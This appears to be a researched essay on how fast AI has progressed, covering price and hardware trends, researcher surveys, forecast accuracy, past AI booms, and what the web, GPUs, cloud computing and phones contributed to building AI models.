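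Electricity is also an easy technology to outpace, because much of its price pays for fuel, which doesn't steadily get cheaper as chips do. Nagy and colleagues did not expect coal-fired power to fall in cost at all. Memory is a better comparison, because it depends on the same kind of manufacturing as AI chips. The chart understates AI's progress in one way, because ChatGPT's answers have become much better while a megabyte of memory has stayed the same. It overstates progress in another by fixing the answer at 75 words, since a reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

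Meeker and colleagues write that the cost per token of running language models fell by 99.7% between 2022 and 2024. This closely matches Epoch AI's table, in which the price of reaching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from $20 to 7 cents. That is the price of matching an old model, and customers who wanted the newest one did not see a comparable drop.

The deck also repeats Nvidia's claim that its 2024 chips use 105,000 times less energy per token than its 2014 chips. Epoch AI found that calculations per unit of energy rose only 28% a year for chips used in AI training, or about 12-fold in ten years. The remaining factor of nearly 9,000 probably comes from less precise arithmetic, better software, and the choice of a modern model for the comparison, which the older chip was not designed to run.

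### Earlier jumps

Technological progress has sped up suddenly before. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing barely fell before World War II and then began to fall by more than a third each year. The best estimate for the date of the change is 1944, when the first electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones. The new pace lasted for decades, although it slowed for a time in the 1970s.

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 1.7-fold a year, from $95 million in 2001 to $3 million at the start of 2008. It then fell at least fourfold before the end of 2008, after NHGRI's centers switched in January to machines that read many fragments of DNA at once. So for a year, the cost of at least one earlier technology fell nearly as fast as AI prices are falling by the lower estimates.

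Both cases resemble the jump in AI test scores when reasoning models appeared in 2024, since each followed a change in method. Computing in the 1940s may be the closer parallel, because AI has kept its faster pace for two years. But nobody can say which jump was larger, because the AI jump is measured in test points and the other two in dollars.

The claim that AI progress is unprecedented is therefore strongest for the fall in the price of a fixed level of AI performance, and weakest for AI hardware. The table compares AI's yearly rates with the fastest of the earlier technologies' rates given above.

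| Quantity | AI's yearly factor | Fastest earlier case | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls 5- to 10-fold | Genome sequencing: at least 4-fold in 2008. Computing: 2.1-fold in 1985–1995 | Partly. AI's figure covers 19 months and includes software and competition |
| Computing power per dollar | Rises 1.5-fold | Computing: 2.1-fold in 1985–1995 | Mostly, though AI's figure covers only about three years |
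| Computing power of AI chips sold | Rises 2.5-fold | Genome sequencing: 3.3-fold in 2008–2015 | Roughly. Both describe a whole industry |
| Compute used for leading training runs | Rises 5-fold | Genome sequencing: 3.3-fold in 2008–2015 | No. It compares single projects with an industry |
| Time horizon | Rises about 10-fold | None | No. Earlier technologies have no similar measure |

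## Have people with long careers in AI seen anything like it before?

Most researchers who have answered questions about the pace of AI said that their area had sped up, but most of them had worked in it for only about five years. The few with much longer careers disagree with one another. Written forecasts are better evidence than memory, and for the past two years most have underestimated the pace of progress.

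### What researchers said in 2016, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. Asked whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their career, 67% said the second and 10% said the first. (A table in the paper gives 65% and 11%.) The median career length was six years.

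The question was narrower than this summary suggests. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. It asked which area of AI people had worked in longest, and in which half of their time there progress had been faster. An answer could therefore be about speech recognition or robot planning and say nothing about AI as a whole. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same wording, so the answers are comparable over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

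| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 60% | 17% |

The share reporting a speed-up was highest in 2016, well before ChatGPT. This doesn't mean AI was speeding up more in 2016 than in 2023, because each person compared two periods from their own career. Someone who joined the field in 2018 was comparing 2021–2023 with a period that was already fast. The 2023 answers were also given before reasoning models appeared, and therefore before nearly all of the speed-up that Epoch AI and METR measured.

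Steady growth could produce the same answers. If a field's abilities double every year for six years, they go from 1 to 8 in the first three years and from 8 to 64 in the last three. Most people would call the last three years faster, although the doubling time never changed. People may also remember recent advances better than old ones, and researchers whose area stalled may have moved to another area or stopped publishing at these conferences.

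Researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. If each area kept up its average speed, the median one would reach human level 19 years after the 2023 survey. That is fast, but it hardly suggests that most of them saw progress as explosive.

Two other large surveys asked different questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people on topics such as reasoning, agents and ethics for its 2025 report on the future of AI research (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). About a fifth of them were students (AAAI, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), but mainly about the future. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth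 wave, which asked for new forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 and of METR's time horizons.

### How long is a career in AI?

"I have never seen anything like this in my career" means little if the career is short, and in a fast-growing field most careers are. Suppose a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves. The share of its members with less than T years' experience is then

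share = 1 − (1 + g)^(−T)

At 15% annual growth, 75% of the field would have less than ten years' experience. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences, and the survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) contacted 2,652 from the same two conferences in 2018, which suggests slightly faster growth of 17.5% a year. If that rate continued, 80% of researchers would have less than ten years' experience and only 4% would have more than twenty. Half would have less than 4.3 years, which is close to the median of five years in their area that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint about the 2023 survey.

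Some people also leave the field, which makes the share of newcomers even larger, because more people have to join for the field to grow at the same rate. The number of authors contacted is only a rough measure of the field's size, since it depends partly on how many email addresses the organizers could find, but other evidence also shows rapid growth. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of researchers who work on language, finds that the number publishing at that field's main venues has risen dramatically, with more newcomers each year.

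On these assumptions, the typical AI researcher of 2026 entered the field around the time ChatGPT came out. Only about one in ten was working in it in 2012, when AlexNet started the deep learning boom, and far fewer were working in it in the 1980s.

The surveys also underrepresented veterans. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who didn't reply. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

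### What the veterans compare it with

Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but had changed his mind. Earlier that year he had told CBS that AI was comparable in scale to the Industrial Revolution or electricity, or maybe the wheel. Douglas Hofstadter, who has studied machine intelligence for about as long, said in a podcast in mid-2023 that goals he had thought unreachable were being reached at an "accelerating pace", citing chess in 1997 and then Go.

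Yann LeCun, who began working on neural networks in the 1980s, said at an Nvidia conference in March 2025 that generation after generation of researchers had found a new method and expected it to lead to human-level AI within about ten years. He said he had seen three such generations himself and thought the one betting on language models was wrong too.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who finished his doctorate in 1981, takes a similar view. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions about AI, robots and self-driving cars, and he scores them every January. In the 2024 edition he placed ChatGPT in a long line of hype cycles he had lived through. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, he also led the AAAI report's chapter on the gap between how people perceive AI and what it can do. About 170 people, 36% of those who took the AAAI survey,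 chose to answer the questions on this topic, according to *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Hinton and Hofstadter compare what AI can do with what they had expected, while LeCun and Brooks compare today's excitement with past excitement. AI could be improving faster than ever while people still expect too much of it. Only Hofstadter was really talking about the pace of progress. All four spoke before the fall of 2026, when AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics. Journalists like to interview eminent people who have changed their minds, so such statements are a poor guide to what most veterans think.

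### The booms of the 1960s and 1980s

AI researchers have been this impressed before. In the decade after the field got its name in 1956, programs proved theorems in logic, solved algebra problems and played respectable checkers, all new for a machine. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

But methods that worked on small puzzles usually failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew far too quickly. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed. James Lighthill's critical report led Britain to cut most of its university AI research after 1973, and the Pentagon's research agency cut its support at about the same time. Researchers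 call this the first AI winter.

The second boom was in expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. One of them, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan began a ten-year national project to build computers for this kind of reasoning, and American and British programs followed. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the systems failed badly on cases nobody had foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, as ordinary workstations became just as good and cheaper. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has written that when she got her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

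At a AAAI meeting in 1984, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two of the best-known researchers of the time, warned that expectations had risen too high and that an AI winter would follow.

The third boom began in 2012 and hasn't ended. That year, AlexNet had an error rate of about 15% in the main image-recognition contest, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. The researchers who told Grace and colleagues in 2016 that progress had sped up were mostly describing this period. For them, the current wave continues a boom that has lasted nearly their whole careers.

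The two winters show that excitement among experts is a poor guide to what happens next. Those experts may still have been right that progress was fast at the time, since the field went from nothing to a program that proves theorems within a few years. The current boom is much larger commercially. A standard textbook puts the whole AI industry's sales in the billions of dollars in 1988, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Investment could still collapse, as it did in 1987, but far more customers now pay to use AI.

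### Forecasts written down in advance

A forecast with a date on it can't be adjusted later to fit what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that many papers begin by saying that progress has been fast, but few people say whether anyone predicted it.

The table compares some dated forecasts with the results. For the researcher surveys, the date is the one by which respondents, taken together, gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

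| What AI would do | Who forecast it, and when | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | Researchers, 2016 | About 2050 | November 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Researchers, 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |
| The same | Researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
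| Complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time | Most members of the expert panel | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Earn OpenAI and Anthropic $90 billion a year | Superforecasters | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | In 2023, researchers still expected it to take years |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about how fluids flow. Less than two years earlier, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that such a result was about thirty years away. Researchers had moved their forecast later between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

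Surveys like these are sensitive to wording. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the others gave the chance that it would happen by fixed dates. The first question led to a forecast of 17 years for AI that beats people at every task, and the second led to 34 years. Halving the thirty-year forecast for mathematics would still leave fifteen years, so an effect of this size is too small to explain that error.

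Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the forecasts of several groups with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd himself expected the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark to be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 40% a year before then.

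Todd gives two reasons for these mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that, near the bottom of a test's S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The 2016 survey also contained forecasts that turned out to be too early, such as the one about laundry. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* graded the milestones whose dates had come up, using the Brier score:

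score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the researchers gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Some of the grading was subjective, and the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 when the author changed his mind about two milestones, one of them the video game StarCraft.

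Grace and colleagues compared forecasts of when AI would be able to do 18 tasks. For 15 of them, researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016. This suggests that the 2016 forecasts were often too optimistic, but the count overstates how often. Respondents had to give a number of years even for tasks AI could arguably do already, so dates that were close in 2016 could hardly move except to become later.

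Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train radiologists and employ them in large numbers. He also says he used to expect AI smarter than people to take much longer than he now does.

The forecasts that proved too fast in 2025 and 2026 came mainly from the leaders of AI companies and the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd finds that what the company leaders expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the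 largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

By November 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters thought they had become too cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup from AI in work at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied on METR's estimate of that speedup, which had a wide range, so the lead could easily be smaller or larger.

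Dates for human-level AI are less useful, because nobody can check them yet. The researchers' median forecast was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A small group who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the change was too uncertain to mean much. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the jump to 2047 reflects real progress or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 forecast was 24 years away, which fits that habit, but the 2016 forecast was 45 years away.

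Other technologies have also beaten forecasts. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for many years, and early forecasts of mobile phone use were often far too low. Experts generally seem slow to believe in fast growth. AI stands out for the size of the error in mathematics, where the researchers were about thirty years out on something that happened within two years.

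## What did the internet, mobile phones and the cloud contribute to building AI?

ChatGPT reached its users through phones and internet connections they already had. The same technologies may also have supplied much of what companies needed to build the models. Meeker and colleagues write that AI's creators are taking advantage of "ever-growing digital datasets that have been in the making for over three decades".

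AI may have used some of what these technologies contributed without needing it. Without a particular contribution, AI might have been impossible, or it might only have arrived later or cost more. Nobody can test this directly, but a few episodes come close to an experiment, and simple arithmetic helps assess some of the other contributions.

### The parts of AlexNet

AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, is a good first example because it was small and its makers described it in detail. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs a picture through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The computer works out those shifts using a method called backpropagation, which goes layer by layer from the output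 back to the input.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe an eight-layer network with 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled photographs, going through the full set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an article for the Computer History Museum.

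| Part | What AlexNet used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories | Flickr and image search engines |
| Labels | Workers who checked what each photograph contained | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks |
| Chips | Two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards | Video games on PCs |
| Software | Krizhevsky's own code, on Nvidia's CUDA system | University research, and Nvidia's attempt to sell graphics chips to scientists |
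| Main method | A convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, and backpropagation | Research from the 1960s to the 1980s |
| Newer methods | A simpler type of artificial neuron, and "dropout", which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random during training | Research published shortly before |

The internet supplied the data and the labor. Mobile phones and rented computing power had no visible part in it.

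### Pictures and labels

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton. By 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The team took categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and entered the words for each one into several search engines, sometimes in other languages too, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). Each picture therefore came with a proposed label, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked whether it contained the object.

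Human checking made the labels much more accurate. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gathered 1.45 million pictures for 100 of the ImageNet categories without it, and only 10 to 50% of the labels were right, depending on the category.

Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to label ImageNet's pictures. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that Li and a graduate student calculated this would take more than 18 years, and that Mechanical Turk cut it to two. That estimate was for the whole collection, but the contest that AlexNet won used about 1.4 million pictures, a tenth of the total, which the students could have labeled in just under two years at the same rate. Mechanical Turk made ImageNet much larger, but AlexNet could probably have been built without Mechanical Turk.

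Training on the ImageNet pictures outside the contest set helped AlexNet only a little. Krizhevsky and colleagues got their winning error rate of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all of ImageNet. Five networks trained only on the contest pictures reached 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up.

The pictures would have been harder to find without the web. In 2010, the main earlier contest had 19,737 pictures of 20 kinds of object, while the first ImageNet contest had 74 times as many pictures. Photo agencies owned large archives, so a rich company could perhaps have bought enough pictures, but a university group could not. Photographs from phones probably played a small part, since the team finished the first version of ImageNet in 2009, before most people had a smartphone.

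In 2011, Dan Cireşan and others in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests without ImageNet, using DanNet, a convolutional network that they trained on graphics chips. Hsu notes that DanNet used smaller sets of pictures and did not change the field. A computer vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM recalls telling Geoffrey Hinton that skeptics would want to see results on the real-world datasets they used. ImageNet provided a public test as well as training data.

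Hinton's students had their first successes with graphics chips in speech recognition, where the standard test recordings dated from the 1980s. So even without pictures from the web, neural networks might have convinced people through speech, perhaps a few years later.

### Text and code

Language models need no Mechanical Turk workers for their basic training, because the text already contains the answers. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training reduces the average error:

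loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. People wrote the text for their own reasons, so the developer did not have to pay for the right answers.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, three Google researchers had argued for using data of this kind (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They doubted that anyone would find neat formulas for language and recommended building models from the "large amounts of unlabeled, noisy data" that people produce anyway. The web was by far the largest supply of such data.

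The table compares the training text of GPT-3 and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both models' developers published the details. The GPT-3 figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the Olmo 3 figures come from *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Source | GPT-3, 2020 | Olmo 3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | 60% | 76.1% |
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 22% | – |
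| Books | 16% | – |
| Academic documents | – | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | – | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | – | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | – | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 0.04% |
| Tokens used | 300 billion | 5.9 trillion |

(The GPT-3 column adds up to 101% because of rounding, and Olmo 3's Wikipedia figure includes Wikibooks.) Almost everything in both columns reached the developers over the internet, even the books and academic papers.

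Developers discard most web text before training. The Olmo 3 team cut 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to 3.15 billion, or about one in 80, by removing spam, duplicates and pages in other languages. Internet users also helped to sort good material from bad, usually without knowing it. OpenAI favored pages that people on Reddit had recommended. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the code in an earlier Olmo model's training data came only from GitHub projects with at least two stars, which users give to projects they like.

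Wikipedia's share fell because it is small and the rest of the data grew. While training GPT-3, OpenAI went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of its Common Crawl text. This recipe is still in use. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) describes a set of research models trained on the same data mix as Olmo 3.

The companies with the best models no longer publish such lists. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) recovers some of this information from their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A developer builds a tokenizer by repeatedly joining the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the joins reveals roughly what was in the sample. The paper estimates that the sample was 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 58% for Claude. A tokenizer's sample can differ a lot from the text a model trains on, so these figures suggest only that both companies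 had collected a great deal of code.

In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack argues that generative AI in its current form would probably not have been possible without Common Crawl. Common Crawl is an archive of web pages that a small nonprofit has been collecting since 2008, and anyone can download it free from Amazon's cloud. It saved developers a lot of work, especially those at universities. But Google had been copying the web for its search engine since the 1990s, and any company with a few hundred engineers could have written a crawler. Baack's claim is therefore more convincing when applied to the web as a whole than to Common Crawl.

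### A language model without the web

One experiment comes close to testing what the web contributed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computing.

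The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The old-text model did much worse on knowledge questions, although about half of the overall gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. It also did far worse on programming, where its few correct programs were single lines or small changes to examples it had just been given.

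In *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), talkie scored 55.8% on a set of easier school science questions, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest model of 2019, and 77.4% for a small Chinese model from 2025. Talkie also scored one point higher than GPT-2 XL on a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. But talkie has about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

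Some of talkie's weakness comes from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Web pages don't have this problem because people typed them into a computer.

The amount of text was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, nearly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion. A world without the web would also have had everything printed since 1930, which talkie couldn't use for copyright reasons, and software companies would have had plenty of their own code. But even these old books were digitized partly because of the internet. Nearly 98% of the text that Luo and colleagues used came from Harvard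 books, which Google scanned for its book search, and another historical model sometimes prints "Digitized by Google".

A fairly capable language model would probably have been possible without the web. It would have been much worse at programming, and it would have come later because somebody would have had to scan millions of books and correct the resulting text. Olmo 3 also used about 23 times as much text as talkie, and that much would probably have been hard to find in print.

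### Sharing papers and software

The internet also let researchers copy each other's work almost immediately. Krizhevsky and colleagues put their code for graphics chips online, where anyone with a suitable card could use it. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and colleagues built, and almost all did afterwards.

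Tools mattered in earlier decades too. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) points out that until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly worked in Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Free software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s. Backpropagation still spread through books and journals in the 1980s, so the internet probably made sharing faster rather than making it possible, though nobody seems to have measured how much faster.

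### Graphics chips came from games

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. Neural networks are the main example. They need huge numbers of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, but an ordinary processor works through instructions mostly one after another and waits for data from memory. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built special chips for neural networks, but most of these projects ended because there was no consumer market to pay for the next version. By one estimate Hooker cites, designing a new chip takes two or three years and costs $30 million to $80 million.

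Video game players provided the market for the graphics chips later used in AI. Drawing a three-dimensional scene, like training a neural network, involves many simple calculations at once, and players wanted faster graphics every year. The cards in Krizhevsky's computer sold for about $500 each when they came out. Nvidia had released CUDA a few years earlier to let people use its chips for other work, such as weather simulation, and had spent heavily on it with little success. According to Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Nvidia refused Hinton's request for a free card.

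Estimates of how much these chips sped up training differ widely. Nvidia's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* puts the speedup for neural networks at 10 to 20 times, while Understanding AI says AlexNet trained hundreds of times faster than it would have on an ordinary processor. Without the chips, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken seven weeks to four months by Nvidia's figure, or about three years if the speedup was 200 times. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it, which would have been hopeless with three-year runs and very slow even with four-month ones.

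A large company could have managed without graphics chips. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognize cats. Hooker notes that a year later, another team did the same task with four graphics chips and two processor cores. Without video games, only companies like Google might have been able to afford to study neural networks, at least until someone built special chips.

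Some researchers think luck matters less in the lottery than Hooker's name for it suggests. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence what hardware companies build, for instance by writing software for a new type of chip before it is widely available. Researchers have had such influence since AlexNet, as Nvidia now designs its chips for AI. The argument is less helpful in explaining the 1990s, when researchers built their own chips and ran out of money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that current chips may favor one type of language model over others that might be better. Hooker admits that "it is hard to model the counterfactual" of how an idea would have done on different hardware.

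### Ideas older than the web

The core methods depended even less on the internet, phones or the cloud. By Hooker's dates, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and again in the 1980s, when it became widely known. Yann LeCun combined it with convolutional networks in 1989. In 1997, when under 2% of the world's population was online, two researchers in Munich and Switzerland introduced the LSTM, a network that can carry information across a long sequence. It later became standard in speech recognition and translation.

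In a 1998 paper, LeCun described a network for reading documents with seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet has eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters. Understanding AI finds few other differences in their design and argues that LeCun lacked both the chips and the pictures to train a network as large as AlexNet. If so, neither the lack of pictures from the web nor the lack of graphics chips fully explains the delay between the two networks.

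AlexNet's newer methods also mattered. In a small test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, its simpler type of neuron made training six times faster, not far below the speedup Nvidia estimated for its own chips. The team also cropped and mirrored each photograph to make many slightly different versions, which helped keep the network from simply memorizing the photographs.

### The cloud

To search the whole web, Google had to make thousands of cheap computers work as one. In 2004 its engineers described MapReduce, a system that divides a large job among many machines and repeats any part that fails. Some of the same people later worked on the network that ran on 16,000 cores. Training a network on many machines involves a similar division. Each of n machines works on different examples and calculates a proposed change g to the parameters w, and the system then applies the average:

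w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where η sets the size of each step. The machines must exchange these numbers constantly, so the connections between them need to be very fast. Scientific supercomputers had already solved much of this problem in the 1990s, and a large AI cluster resembles one of them more than it resembles a warehouse of web servers.

Google also built AI chips because of the demand it expected on its data centers. In 2013 its engineers calculated that the company would need twice as much computing capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It built the TPU, a chip for running neural networks, and had it working in its data centers by 2015. Mobile phones contributed to AI hardware in this case, since people mostly used voice search on them.

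By 2020, a home computer was no longer enough for leading research. Training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations. Even if Krizhevsky's two graphics cards had had enough memory and run at their maximum speed, they would have taken about 3,000 years.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a machine for OpenAI with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips, hosted in its Azure cloud, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, in collaboration with OpenAI, unveils AI supercomputer* (2020). Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. The cloud business gave OpenAI a partner that knew how to build and run such a machine and could pay for it. The machine was new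 and built for OpenAI alone, not assembled from idle web servers.

Other organizations could also have built a supercomputer like Microsoft's. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020), Microsoft claimed that its machine would rank among the five most powerful publicly known. Summit, a US government supercomputer that opened in 2018, had more than 27,000 graphics chips of the type OpenAI used for GPT-3. In 2022, an international group of researchers used a public supercomputer in France to train BLOOM, a language model about as large as GPT-3. They finished two years after GPT-3 and had its example to copy. Without the cloud, large language models would probably have arrived somewhat later and at public research centers.

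Profits from search and software may have mattered as much as the computers. Within months of AlexNet's success, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had set up. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The original version trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, so Google's main contribution was paying the researchers, which it did with money from search advertising. Microsoft still earned much of its money from Windows and Office, products of the PC era, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

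### Phones

The best argument that phones contributed to AI is that they helped fund the manufacturing that AI chips rely on. Nvidia designs its AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. TSMC spends many billions of dollars developing each new manufacturing process, which fits more transistors on a chip, and can recover that money only by selling chips in huge numbers. In 2019 and 2020, about half of its revenue came from smartphone chips.

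Phones also got new chipmaking processes first. Apple used TSMC's 7-nanometer process in iPhones in 2018 and its 5-nanometer process in 2020. Nvidia's leading AI chips moved to the 7-nanometer process in 2020 and to a version of the 5-nanometer process in 2022. Apple's orders helped TSMC fix early problems and pay for equipment before Nvidia needed these processes for its large chips.

This link did not exist for AlexNet. TSMC made the chips in AlexNet's graphics cards with a process whose first products, in 2009, included graphics chips, and Apple didn't become a major TSMC customer until 2014.

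By a rough calculation, phones may have brought AI progress forward by about six months. This assumes that AI chips would be two years behind without them. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so a two-year lag would have made a given training run cost about 2.2 times as much. Developers have been increasing training compute fivefold a year, and at that rate a 2.2-fold increase takes about six months. The real figure could be smaller, because makers of PCs and game consoles also wanted better chips, or larger if nobody else had paid for the newest factories.

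Phones also produce enormous numbers of photographs, videos and voice recordings, many of which end up on the web, where developers collect them. But published datasets rarely record which device a file came from, so it is hard to tell how much they depend on phones. Talkie's results suggest that text models do not depend on phones very much.

The table gives a judgment on each contribution. "Strong" means there is good evidence that AI would have been clearly later, worse or more expensive without that contribution.

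| Inheritance | Main evidence | Without it | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and code | Levine and colleagues' comparison of old text with web text | Later, with less knowledge and much weaker programming | Strong |
| Web pictures | ImageNet's size; DanNet's limited influence | A few years later, and much more expensive | Strong |
| Mechanical Turk | Labeling time cut from 18 years to two | More expensive, but AlexNet still possible | Moderate |
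| Shared papers and software | Fast switch to neural networks after AlexNet | Later | Moderate, with no direct test |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft's machine for OpenAI; BLOOM as a counterexample | Perhaps two years later | None for AlexNet, strong by 2020 |
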